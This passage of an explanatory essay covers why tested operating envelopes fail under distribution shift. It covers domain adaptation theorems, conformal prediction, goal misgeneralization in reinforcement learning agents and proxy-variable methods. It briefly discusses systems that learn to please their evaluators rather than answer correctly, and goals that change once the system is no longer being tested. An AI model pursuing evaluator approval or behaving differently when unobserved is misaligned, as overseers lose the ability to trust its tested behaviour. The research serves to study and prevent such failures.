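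A longer list of conditions can still help a great deal. Suppose engineers in the alternating example also record whether each position is odd or even, and the learner may use this in its rules. One classifier now labels every point correctly, so λ is zero. But the source contains only even positions and the target only odd ones, so half the divergence rises from 0.001 to 1. The bound is still 1, but the engineers can now detect the danger without target labels. They therefore have a good theoretical reason to search for missing variables, although they can't tell from the recorded data when the search is complete.

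*Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) gives conditions that do guarantee a limit on error. If the correct answer for each input is the same in the source and the target, and every input is at least C times as likely in the source as in the target, then the target error is at most the source error divided by C. For example, if no input is more than twice as common in deployment (the target) as in testing (the source), C is ½, and a 1% error rate can rise to at most 2%.

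For an envelope, this comparison has to include the latent variables. In the earlier example, the system's failure rate rose from 1.59% to 18.7% when a hidden condition went from 1% of cases to 30%. From the recorded conditions alone, C would appear to be 1, which would mean the failure rate can't rise. With the hidden condition included, C is 1/30, which allows a failure rate up to thirty times the measured one, and the actual rise is within this limit.

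### Making the two settings look alike

Some developers try to remove the divergence by training a neural network to convert inputs into internal features that have the same distribution in the source and the target. They also train a classifier on those features to do well on the source. This training reduces the first two terms of the bound, but it can increase λ.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with numbers on a line. The source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 for those above −½. The target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 for those below 1½. A classifier that answers 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no errors on either set, so λ starts at zero. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both sets evenly over the interval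 from 0 to 1, and the divergence disappears. But the correct label is now 1 in the upper half of the interval for source inputs and in the lower half for target inputs. Any classifier that uses the converted values has source and target errors that add up to 1, so improving it on the source makes it worse on the target.

Matching the inputs also causes errors when the correct answers occur in different proportions in training and deployment. Suppose half the training scans show a disease, but only a tenth of the deployment scans do. If a program's internal features have the same distribution in both settings, it must flag the same share of scans in both. A program that flags 50% is wrong about at least 40% of the deployment scans, and one that flags 10% is wrong about at least 40% of the training scans. For any share in between, the two error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points.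 Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this type, though it is looser than the one calculated here.

They also tested the problem on three collections of digit images that differ in how often each digit appears. Accuracy on the target rose quickly, usually within ten passes, and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source continued to improve. A developer who watched only the source accuracy and the similarity of the features would have kept training after target accuracy had peaked.

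### How much more data would help

In principle, unlabelled target inputs can reveal which part of the source the target resembles. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) showed that this can take an impractical amount of data even in very favourable conditions. The paper assumed a covariate shift in which no input is more than twice as common in the target as in the source. The learner also knows that all target inputs have the same label and only has to find out whether it is 0 or 1, which one labelled target example would reveal.

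Without it, no algorithm can reliably succeed if the total number of source and target examples is less than

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × N),

where N is the number of possible inputs, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of exceeding it. A black-and-white image of only 8 by 8 pixels has about 18 billion billion possible versions. With ε and δ both at 10%, the learner would need more than three billion examples.

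The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem, where a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. In a hard case, half the possible inputs are labelled 1 and half 0, and the target contains only one of the halves. To tell which half, the learner needs an input that appears in both the labelled source sample and the unlabelled target sample. Ben-David and Urner also proved that in some of these settings most of the large sample can be unlabelled target inputs, which are much easier to collect.

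### Promising a set of answers

A developer can make a weaker promise by having the system return several possible answers. In conformal prediction, a classifier outputs a set of labels, and the developer guarantees how often the set will contain the correct one. A skin classifier might return "mole or melanoma". To calibrate the system, the developer scores how badly the correct label fits the classifier's output on each held-out example, then finds a cut-off that 90% of the scores meet, much as Christensen and colleagues set the threshold of their envelope. The set for a new example contains every label whose score meets the cut-off. It will include the correct label at least 90% of the time if new examples come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

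This weaker guarantee has the same problem when the distribution changes. Doula (2026), in *Conformal Calibration Transfer*, proved that a method without target labels must return almost every possible label in the worst case to keep its guarantee under every possible shift. Suppose there are 100 labels and the guaranteed coverage is 90%. Without target labels, the method can't rule out that every target case is a fox, so its sets must include "fox" at least 90% of the time. The same is true of each of the other 99 labels, and the method can't distinguish these possibilities, so its sets must contain at least 90 labels on average.

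The problem also affects forecasts made one after another, such as hourly predictions of electricity demand. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) shows that no method that forecasts a bounded range can guarantee an error rate below a limit at every moment under unknown shifts. The past data and the current input may look normal just before the outcome falls outside the range.

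Prediction sets with an average coverage of 90% can also miss one class almost every time. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, therefore studied coverage for each class separately. They proved that source labels and unlimited unlabelled target inputs don't determine the smallest sets that would cover every class. In one experiment, they calibrated a program that recognises human actions on one collection of recordings and applied it to another made with different sensors. The target coverage was 90%, but the average was 50% and the worst class had zero. When they moved an image classifier from clip art to photographs, average coverage was 98%, but one class had only 19%. Calibrating each class separately on the clip art raised the worst class's coverage to 86%, but the same method barely helped with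 the action recordings. Nothing in the source calibration showed beforehand which result to expect.

Developers can obtain useful prediction sets again if they assume something about the shift. Doula considers a company that replaces a sensor and collects unlabelled pairs of readings in which the old and new sensors observed the same thing. A program learns from these pairs to translate the old labelled data into the new format. The method then compares the classifier's confidence on translated and real readings. If the gap is up to four percentage points and the permitted miss rate is 10%, the method calibrates for 6%. The guarantee depends on changes in confidence keeping pace with changes in actual error, which would not happen if the classifier became confidently wrong. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) instead bases its guarantee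 on an assumed limit on the size of the shift. In both cases, developers need knowledge beyond the unlabelled inputs to justify the assumption.

### How much the theorems prove

One objection to these theorems is that they describe worst cases. Real-world labels seldom alternate from one point to the next, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues themselves write that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) makes a related criticism of the hardness results. It argues that they show one subclass of problems is difficult, but have no implications for the problems of most interest, those a learner could solve efficiently without shift.

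Smoothness is one property that could exclude the bad cases. Ben-David reports a guarantee for a simple method that gives each target input the label of the nearest source example. The guarantee requires a covariate shift, a source that isn't too sparse where the target is dense, and labels that rarely differ between nearby inputs. The alternating points violate the last requirement everywhere. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of input variables grows. With 14 variables, halving the part of the error bound that depends on sample size takes 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times as many examples.

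The worst-case objection is right that an incomplete envelope may work very well. However, a regulator who grants a permit has to decide about a particular system, and the theorems show that unlabelled data can't establish that the system is one of the easy cases. The developer has to use knowledge of the task to argue that it is. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues suggest that an expert in the field should be able to judge whether an assumption is true, and they thought very few of the assumptions then in use met this and their other requirements. The typical size of conditional shifts in practice is a separate, empirical question.

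Another reply is that every impossibility result above assumes developers have no target labels, when they can often get some. In the alternating example, one labelled target point would almost certainly expose the mistake. For the system whose failure rate rose from 1.59% to 18.7%, a random sample of 50 labelled deployment cases would contain about nine failures, compared with fewer than one at the test failure rate. Developers can also train on the new labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analyse learners that minimise a weighted average of source and target error. Giving target error a weight of α multiplies the penalty from the divergence and λ by 1 − α, but a high weight on a small target sample makes the result more sensitive to chance.

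Labelling examples from the deployment is the most practical answer to the theorems, but the number needed depends on how strong the guarantee must be. If a system handles 50 cases without failure, its failure rate could still be nearly 6% at 95% confidence. On an action-recognition test with 60 classes, Han and colleagues' method needs 74 labelled examples per class, or 4,440 in total, to set a finite cut-off for every class at 90% coverage and 95% joint confidence. The labels also describe only the deployment they came from, so operators would have to keep collecting them as conditions change.

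A learner may also refuse to work on data that look too different from its training data. In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) designed learners that receive labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs, then either reject the test set or accept it and produce a model. The paper proves two guarantees, each with high probability. If the learner accepts, the model's test error is at most the lowest training error of any network in the class, plus λ and a small margin. If the training and test inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts, so it cannot satisfy the first guarantee by rejecting everything.

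The learners need no assumption about how the test inputs are distributed, which is an advance over methods that must assume the shift is mild. The proofs require that extreme values are rare among the training inputs and that neither the training labels nor the test labels are too extreme. For suitably bounded training inputs and networks with one hidden layer of a standard type, the computing time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. For deeper networks, it can grow much faster as the required accuracy increases. An operator would often prefer to reject individual inputs, as a self-driving car does when it pulls over. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how to convert a learner that accepts or rejects whole test sets into one that does this.

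Letting the learner refuse doesn't protect against a latent variable that can't be detected from the inputs, because λ remains in the certified error. In the coarse version of the alternating example, where the instrument records only pairs of points, the training and test inputs have identical distributions, so the second guarantee requires the learner to accept almost every time. The first guarantee still holds, but λ is 1, so the certificate allows a model that gets every target case wrong.

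## The case from learned goals: failures that depend on what the system learned

Even if developers know every correct answer in advance, they may not know what goal their system has learned. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that books flights for a user called Alice by imitating her past choices. It scores each flight using separate weights for cost, stops and flying at night, and searches for weights that reproduce her choices. Alice once chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 (say, in hundreds of dollars) over two one-stop flights, a night flight costing 4 and a daytime flight costing 8. Another time she chose a non-stop night flight costing 8 over two one-stop flights, a night flight costing 5 and a daytime flight costing 7.

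Alice's real weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for a night flight. But weights of +1, −5 and +2 also reproduce her two choices, because each choice included only one non-stop flight. Suppose the assistant learned those weights and now has to choose between the two flights that Alice took. She would prefer the one costing 7, but the assistant scores it 9 and the other 10, so it books the more expensive one. Both flights are in her records, so a list of permitted prices, stops and departure times based on those records would not have excluded either.

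A second assistant might learn weights of −1, −5 and 0, which also fit the records. It would choose correctly between those two flights, but it would book a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a non-stop daytime flight costing 8, even though Alice would prefer the daytime flight. The two assistants have the same training data and the same envelope, but they fail on different offers.

The failure rate at a permitted setting e and a hidden value u therefore also depends on which goal the system learned. A value of u that is harmless for one system can be disastrous for another with the same test results.

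### A coin that never moved

The best-known demonstration used CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still avoided the enemies and crossed the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This behaviour was consistent across agents trained with ten different random seeds.

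The researchers next put the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels. With a share of 2%, the agents missed the coin much less often, and larger shares reduced the failures further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment but placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. An agent with the original training earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, which suggests it reached coins mostly by accident.

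A designer could have listed the coin's position beforehand, since it is easy to record and a table of the training levels would have shown that it never changed. But the table would also have contained many other constants, including the wall, and the designer would have had to guess which of them the agent relied on. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. The critic, a second part of the system that estimates future reward and guides the agent's training, gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall. The two parts had learned different proxy goals even though they had trained together on the same levels.

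A little variety helped less in another of their games, where a mouse searched a maze for cheese that was originally always in the upper right corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In a third game, the agent earned points by opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. A designer who listed the permitted numbers of keys and chests separately could easily have allowed both kinds of maze, since only the ratio of keys to chests was new.

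### A partner that always knew the way

The agent that followed its partner to coloured spheres is more worrying because nobody had built it to fail. Shah and colleagues took it from another project, whose developers wanted agents to learn by watching others. Those developers trained the agent to predict its partner's position but never rewarded it for following. In some training episodes the partner disappeared partway through, and the agent had to continue from memory.

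The developers had therefore varied whether the partner was present, but not how reliable it was. A designer would not have noticed this from the training records, because they included no unreliable partners. The developers suggested training with a wider range of partners, which could work once someone realises that partners may differ in reliability.

People who evaluate a system during training can play the same role as the partner. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system trained on evaluations that all happen to be correct. The system may learn to give correct answers or to give answers its evaluators would approve. It scores perfectly with either goal until it meets a case that the evaluators get wrong. The variable that separates the two goals is therefore the evaluators' reliability, which the evaluators themselves would struggle to record.

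Sometimes the system causes the decisive change itself. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no reward but destroyed any monster that ran into the agent. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so shields were nearly always worth having. When run for 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes stopped favouring shields once the monsters were gone. The grid size and the starting number of monsters, which a designer might have listed as operating conditions, did not change.

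Shah and colleagues argue that training always leaves many features of the world fixed, such as the absence of a major war or the low price of clean water in rich countries. If any such feature changes, a learned goal might call for different behaviour from the intended one. For example, a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic might have learned to book restaurants, when its user wanted to meet friends wherever she preferred. In an extreme case, the fixed feature could be that the system is being tested. Shah and colleagues also interpret image classifiers' reliance on spurious features as goal misgeneralization.

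This argument shows that a complete list is out of reach, but not how much an incomplete one would miss. Changes in most fixed features may be harmless for most systems. Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples give little information about how likely such failures are, because they designed those examples to produce failures. They would like researchers to estimate what fraction of fixed features cause goal misgeneralization when changed.

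### The same training, different goals

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the same training procedure produces the same goal. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze. The agents differed only in their random seed, which determined the network's starting weights and the training mazes. In the test mazes, each agent could go to a green line or a yellow gem. Many preferred the line and others the gem, and most remained good at navigating. If the designer had intended "go to the line", green lines would make some agents fail but not others.

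The explanation seems to lie in how computers store images, with separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that agents that had learned to find the line through the green channel went to the green line, while those that used the red channel went to the gem. In mazes with plain black backgrounds, agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one, though many had no strong preference. An agent's choice in that test accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Few designers would have thought to list the channel through which an agent detects its target as an operating condition.

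Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained only one agent would have had no reason to suspect that it was the exception.

These results weaken the engineers' reply that a list of conditions can improve with experience. After a failure, developers may add a variable and retrain the system, but the new version may have a different proxy goal and depend on different variables. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour may not hold for another that differs only in its random seed. Engineers can repeat their old tests on each new version, but those tests cover only problems found in earlier versions.

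Developers can also use this variation to find what the training data left open, by training several versions and looking for situations in which they behave differently. Agreement between versions is less informative, since all the CoinRun agents learned the same wrong goal. The size of the effect in practical systems is uncertain, because the mazes were only five squares by five and, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out, pure colours are rare in real images.

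### How a proxy goal passes training

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues, develops a theory of these examples. A level specifies everything that can vary between situations, such as the walls of a maze and the position of the cheese. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return in a level is its expected total reward there, with later rewards counting for less. The first theorem assumes returns between 0 and 1.

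A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. If the cheese is in the corner, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" require the same path. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal earns a true return more than C below the maximum. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can satisfy the proxy goal by going to the corner and staying there, which earns no true reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that Langosco and colleagues formally defined goal-directed behaviour but did not define how low a reward has to be to count as failure. The constant C sets that threshold.

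Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the term "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift" for an increase in the share of C-distinguishing levels from α in training to β in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing.

Training rarely finds the best policy, so assume it can produce any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. By the first theorem, if α is no larger than ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best true return by more than β × C.

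To prove this, the researchers construct such a policy. It pursues the proxy goal on every level, in a way that lowers the return by more than C on C-distinguishing levels and not at all on non-distinguishing levels. Even if it lost all the return on the distinguishing levels, the average return in training would fall by at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, the policy loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

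Suppose C is 0.8, the developers tolerate a shortfall of 1%, and C-distinguishing levels make up 0.5% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels. The policy's shortfall in training is then at most 0.005 × 1, or 0.005, which is half the tolerance. In deployment, its shortfall is more than 0.90 × 0.8, or 0.72, so if the best policy earns the maximum return of 1, this one earns less than 0.28. To be sure of rejecting it, the developers would have to reduce their tolerance to 0.005 × 0.8, or 0.004, and measure average returns precisely enough to detect a difference that small, which would come from about five in every 1,000 training levels.

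The theorem proves only that a bad policy can pass. Whether training will produce one depends on which goals the network and the training algorithm tend to favour, and the theory makes no assumption about this.

Making the system more capable may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of how the world responds to its actions and a separate estimate of reward. A better model of the world makes incompetent failures less likely, but if the reward estimate is biased, the better model also makes the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. Improving a system's skills within its envelope could therefore make a later failure outside the tested mix more harmful.

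### Training against the worst mix of levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for a different objective, minimax regret. A policy's regret in a level is the gap between the highest possible return there and the return the policy earns. An adversary, usually a second program, searches for the mix of levels that gives the policy its highest average regret. Training aims to find the policy for which this highest average regret is lowest.

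The second theorem states that a policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best true return in deployment, whatever mix of levels occurs there. The adversary could have chosen the deployment mix, so the policy's regret on it can't exceed its regret on the worst mix. If the agent can observe which level it is in, a single policy can act optimally in every level, so the best achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mix. With a tolerance of 1%, the loss in deployment is at most 0.01, compared with more than 0.72 in the earlier example. Conversely, any policy within ε of the best return on every mix is within ε of the minimax-regret optimum.

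A tested operating envelope stays valid if performance is acceptable for every value of the hidden factor that can occur. Minimax-regret training aims to achieve this without anyone having to identify the proxy goal or the decisive variable, as long as the adversary can change that variable. For example, an engineer might build a simulator that can put a coin anywhere just to vary the levels, without ever suspecting that the coin's position matters.

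The guarantee covers only the levels in the specified space. If the simulator always puts the coin next to the wall, an agent that runs to the right and ignores the coin can have zero regret in every level, and the theorem doesn't limit what it does when the coin moves. The same would be true of the agent that followed its partner if every simulated partner knew the way. Developers still need to list what can vary, which is easier than listing what matters, but the list can be incomplete.

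The reward must also be correct in the levels that the adversary selects. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but acknowledge that designers may have specified it badly for rare situations. Training would then reinforce the mistake in the levels that should have corrected the goal.

The guarantee weakens further when the agent can't observe everything about its level. Suppose some levels hide a reward behind one of two identical doors, and the agent has time to open only one. Any policy's regret against the worst mix of these levels is at least 0.5. A policy could then lose up to 0.5 on ordinary levels without increasing its worst-case regret, so minimax-regret training doesn't favour policies that do better there. A theorem for such environments adds this possible loss to the tolerance, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement of the objective that could remove the problem.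 The problem is directly relevant to latent variables, because the agent can't observe those that don't show up in the inputs.

Training for the highest return in the worst levels works badly because an adversary can choose mazes in which walls block every path to the cheese, so no policy can earn anything. In experiments with this objective, such mazes filled about 80% of the adversary's collection for most training mixes, and the agents failed to learn even ordinary levels. An impossible maze has zero regret, so an adversary that selects for high regret would not choose it.

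### Results in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three maze games similar to those of Langosco and colleagues. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The third has keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried 0% and 100%. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

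Domain randomisation, the standard method, draws training levels from a fixed mix. In the corner game and the game with keys and chests, it produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish game 1% was enough, and in CoinRun 2% had been enough, so the share needed varies between games.

The threshold depended on how the researchers encoded the agent's input as well as on the levels. In the dish game, they deliberately repeated the dish's position in six layers of the input and gave the cheese only one. When they gave the dish a single layer too, domain randomisation worked fairly well even with few distinguishing levels. The mazes, the reward and the mix of levels were the same in both cases, so a list of operating conditions would have been too. This is some of the clearest evidence that the danger of a shift depends on what the system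 tends to learn.

The researchers compared domain randomisation with two approximations of minimax-regret training. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and replays them. The other also edits stored levels to create similar ones. In the corner game, both methods produced the right goal with 1% of distinguishing levels, and some versions needed fewer. Longer training with domain randomisation did not close the gap. In the dish game, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomisation achieved less than most of the regret-based methods did in 200 million.

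Both regret-based methods still usually produced the wrong goal when distinguishing levels made up less than some share of the original mix. The method that only replays levels can't select a distinguishing level until it has drawn one. In the main experiments, edits to levels couldn't move the cheese. When the researchers allowed edits that could, the agents learned the right goal even if the original mix contained no distinguishing levels. The researchers also tested agents in a single maze with the cheese in 122 different places, and some that did well overall still failed when it was in certain places.

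The worst results came from errors in estimating regret. Calculating regret exactly requires the highest possible return in each level. The researchers could compute this for their small mazes, and with it the editing method succeeded in all three games at every share above zero that they tried. The practical version instead uses the highest return the agent has achieved in the level. In the game with keys and chests, agents seldom achieved a high return in distinguishing levels by chance, so those levels appeared to have little regret. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary domain randomisation.

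Later research has focused on this weakness. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) found that existing regret estimates fail to identify the most difficult levels, and its proposed replacement performed substantially better. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead favours levels that the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. This avoids estimating the best possible return, but it could be a poor way to expose a proxy goal. If an agent always runs past a moved coin, it never solves the levels that contain one, so the method would give those levels low priority even though their regret is high.

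### Predicting which goal a system will learn

If developers could predict a system's goal from its training, they could work out which conditions would expose it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to make such predictions for agents that search mazes for an object of a particular colour and shape. Some agents trained on one target and others on two in succession. The researchers then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which the agent reached first.

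The agents' choices in these unfamiliar mazes were surprisingly predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, then used the scores to predict choices they hadn't used to calculate them. They correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of pairs. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, even for features that the second target didn't have. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent's preference for the second target's new feature was much weaker. Two agents with the same final training could therefore have different preferences because of their earlier training.

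Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history alone. It describes an agent with ten numbers, simulates how training changes them, and uses them to calculate the value of every colour and shape. The model uses the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two.

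This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument from learned goals, in which nobody can tell what a system has learned until it fails. It also suggests that an envelope should be specified for a particular trained system and account for its whole training history. However, Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one random seed for each agent, so they didn't directly measure how much an agent's preferences would change if it were retrained. Their model predicts which of ten colours and shapes an agent will value. They chose and varied these features themselves, so the model can't reveal a preference for any feature they left out.

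## The intermediate view: recorded variables as evidence about unrecorded ones

Recorded variables may provide evidence about conditions that nobody recorded. A bus company may not measure brake wear, but it knows each bus's mileage, and buses with high mileage tend to have worn brakes. On the intermediate view, an operating envelope can therefore be useful without including the latent cause of a failure, provided that it includes a proxy variable (a recorded variable that carries information about that cause) and its designers know something about how the two are related.

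The system described earlier fails in 1% of cases without a hidden condition and in 60% of cases with it. Suppose its engineers also record a warning sign that appears in 80% of cases with the condition and 10% of cases without it. In testing, 1% of cases have the condition, so the sign appears in 10.7% of cases. In deployment, it appears in 31%. The share of deployment cases with the condition must then be (31 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 30%, which raises the failure rate to 18.7%. The engineers can calculate this increase without observing the condition or labelling any deployment cases.

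A weaker sign would be much less useful. If it appeared in 12% of cases with the condition and 10% of cases without it, the engineers would divide by 2 instead of 70. A one-percentage-point error in measuring how often the sign appears would then change the estimated share by 50 points, compared with 1.4 points for the stronger sign.

The calculation also requires knowing beforehand the two failure rates and how often the sign appears with and without the condition. Engineers can't measure these figures directly if nobody has ever observed the condition. Some proxy-variable methods avoid this problem by comparing several settings where the condition is more or less common.

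### How a proxy variable can work

*Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drones from different manufacturers. An engineer wants to predict a drone's performance, such as how long it can hover, from its design. Performance also depends on manufacturing quality, which nobody can observe directly, but an inspector can give each drone a rough grade, which is the proxy variable.

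In this causal diagram, the manufacturer influences quality, quality influences the design, the grade and the performance, and the design also influences the performance. The manufacturer has no direct influence on the grade or the performance. The diagram therefore expresses the latent-shift assumption that manufacturers differ only in how common each level of quality is, and that everything else follows the same pattern at a given level.

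Suppose there are two levels of quality and all the drones have the same design. Factory A's drones pass inspection 70% of the time and hover for 26 minutes on average. Factory B's pass 40% of the time and hover for 20 minutes. The engineer looks for two numbers, one for "pass" and one for "fail", whose weighted average gives the right hovering time for both factories:

0.7 × pass + 0.3 × fail = 26

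0.4 × pass + 0.6 × fail = 20

The solution is 32 minutes for "pass" and 12 minutes for "fail". If 60% of a new factory's drones pass, the engineer can predict an average of 0.6 × 32 + 0.4 × 12 = 24 minutes without measuring quality or flying any of its drones.

The rule that assigns these numbers is called a bridge function, h. In general, it satisfies

expected outcome for design x in setting z = Σ h(x, w) × P(w | x, z), summed over all grades w.

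The numbers needn't describe any real drone. The drones that pass don't hover for 32 minutes on average, because the inspector let some poor ones through. The bridge function corrects for the inspector's mistakes, provided that the inspector makes them equally often at every factory.

### Proxies that blur several conditions together

Earlier methods require a condition called completeness, part of which is that different mixes of hidden conditions always produce different mixes of proxy values. This fails if the proxy is an inspector's grade and the inspector can't tell two levels of quality apart, since exchanging one level for the other leaves the grades unchanged.

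Rahiminasab and colleagues put hidden values that produce the same pattern of grades into one group, called a latent equivalent class, so the engineer only has to track the share of each group. This works only if the source factories meet a rank condition, which means they mix the groups in enough different ways. With three groups, the sources must include three factories where no factory's shares can be calculated by scaling and adding those of the other two.

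If it holds, every new factory is a weighted combination of the old ones. In the example, the factory with a 60% pass rate is two-thirds Factory A and one-third Factory B, so the result is again 24 minutes (two-thirds of 26 plus one-third of 20).

The agent that followed its partner to coloured spheres had no such variety in its training. Even if its developers had recorded some sign of a partner's reliability, the training episodes couldn't have shown how performance changes when reliability falls.

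### Assumptions that the data cannot confirm

Some of these assumptions concern the hidden factor, so the engineer can't confirm them from the records. The latent-shift assumption is the most important of these. Suppose the new factory's inspector is lenient and passes 60% of drones when a colleague would have passed 40%. The engineer would predict an average of 24 minutes when the true average is 20, and couldn't tell from the grades alone whether the factory was better or the inspector more lenient.

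The grouping must also capture the differences in quality that affect performance. Suppose the inspector can't distinguish two kinds of poor drone, one that hovers for 26 minutes and one that hovers for 10. At Factories A and B the two kinds are equally common, so poor drones average 18 minutes, while good ones hover for 28. If 60% of the new factory's drones are good and all the poor ones are of the worse kind, the engineer would still predict an average of 0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × 18, or 24 minutes, but the true average would be 0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × 10, or 20.8 minutes.

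Rahiminasab and colleagues call this requirement compatibility and acknowledge that nobody can test it directly. They suggest testing it indirectly by seeing whether predictions improve when the engineer adds better proxies or more varied sources. If predictions don't improve, the proxy may be missing what matters. But this test needs outcomes from the target.

Engineers can partly check the rank condition by counting the independent patterns of grades across the sources. But three factories can show at most three such patterns, whether there are three groups or ten, so finding three shows that the factories differ, but not that they differ in enough ways.

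The paper also proposes a method for choosing which cases to send to an expert for grading, and tests it on five datasets. In the simplest test, at the largest shift, the method's mean squared error was 0.40, compared with 1.09 for an earlier proxy method and 0.20 for a model with access to all the target data. On American census data, the corresponding figures were 0.132, 0.150 and 0.128. At the smallest shifts, simpler methods sometimes did slightly better. The researchers generated the hidden factor, the proxy and the outcome themselves in every dataset, even when the other variables were real, so the results show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but not how often those assumptions hold. The method also used a few labelled target cases, so it didn't rely on the proxy alone.

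### Splitting a drop in performance

A developer with outcomes from both settings can estimate how much of a loss in performance comes from a change in the recorded variables. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job, then applied it to Maryland. They deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland.

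To find out why, they compared the model's performance on the kinds of people common in both states. They trained a second model to predict which state a person came from, then gave a high weight to anyone from West Virginia or Maryland whom it could easily mistake for a resident of the other state. Reweighting each state's data this way gives two groups with the same mix of recorded characteristics.

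Cai and colleagues then moved from West Virginia to Maryland in three steps. They first changed the mix of people from West Virginia's to the shared one, which lowered accuracy by 0.78 percentage points. Next, they kept that mix but replaced West Virginia's outcomes with Maryland's, which lowered accuracy by another 6.29 points. Finally, they changed the mix to Maryland's, which lowered it by another 1.35 points. About three-quarters of the loss therefore came from the second step, the conditional shift.

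When they trained a new model on West Virginia data that included education, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%. Adding this one variable almost removed the problem, but they knew which variable to add because they had hidden it to create the problem. A developer can see from the split that the relation has changed, but still needs to know enough about employment to suspect that education is missing.

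The same calculation gives very different results for other shifts. This table shows the percentage points of accuracy that each model lost:

| Model and shift | Familiar but harder inputs | Changed relation | Rare or new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Employment, trained only on people aged 25 or under, used on everyone | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
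| Employment, trained on too many people aged 25 or under, used on everyone | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images, older to newer, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, older to newer, training that matches features | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

In the two age examples, the loss came almost entirely from the inputs, and a recorded variable was enough to guide the repair. Adding older people to the training data raised accuracy from 66% to 73% in the first example, and reweighting the existing data raised it from 69% to 80% in the second.

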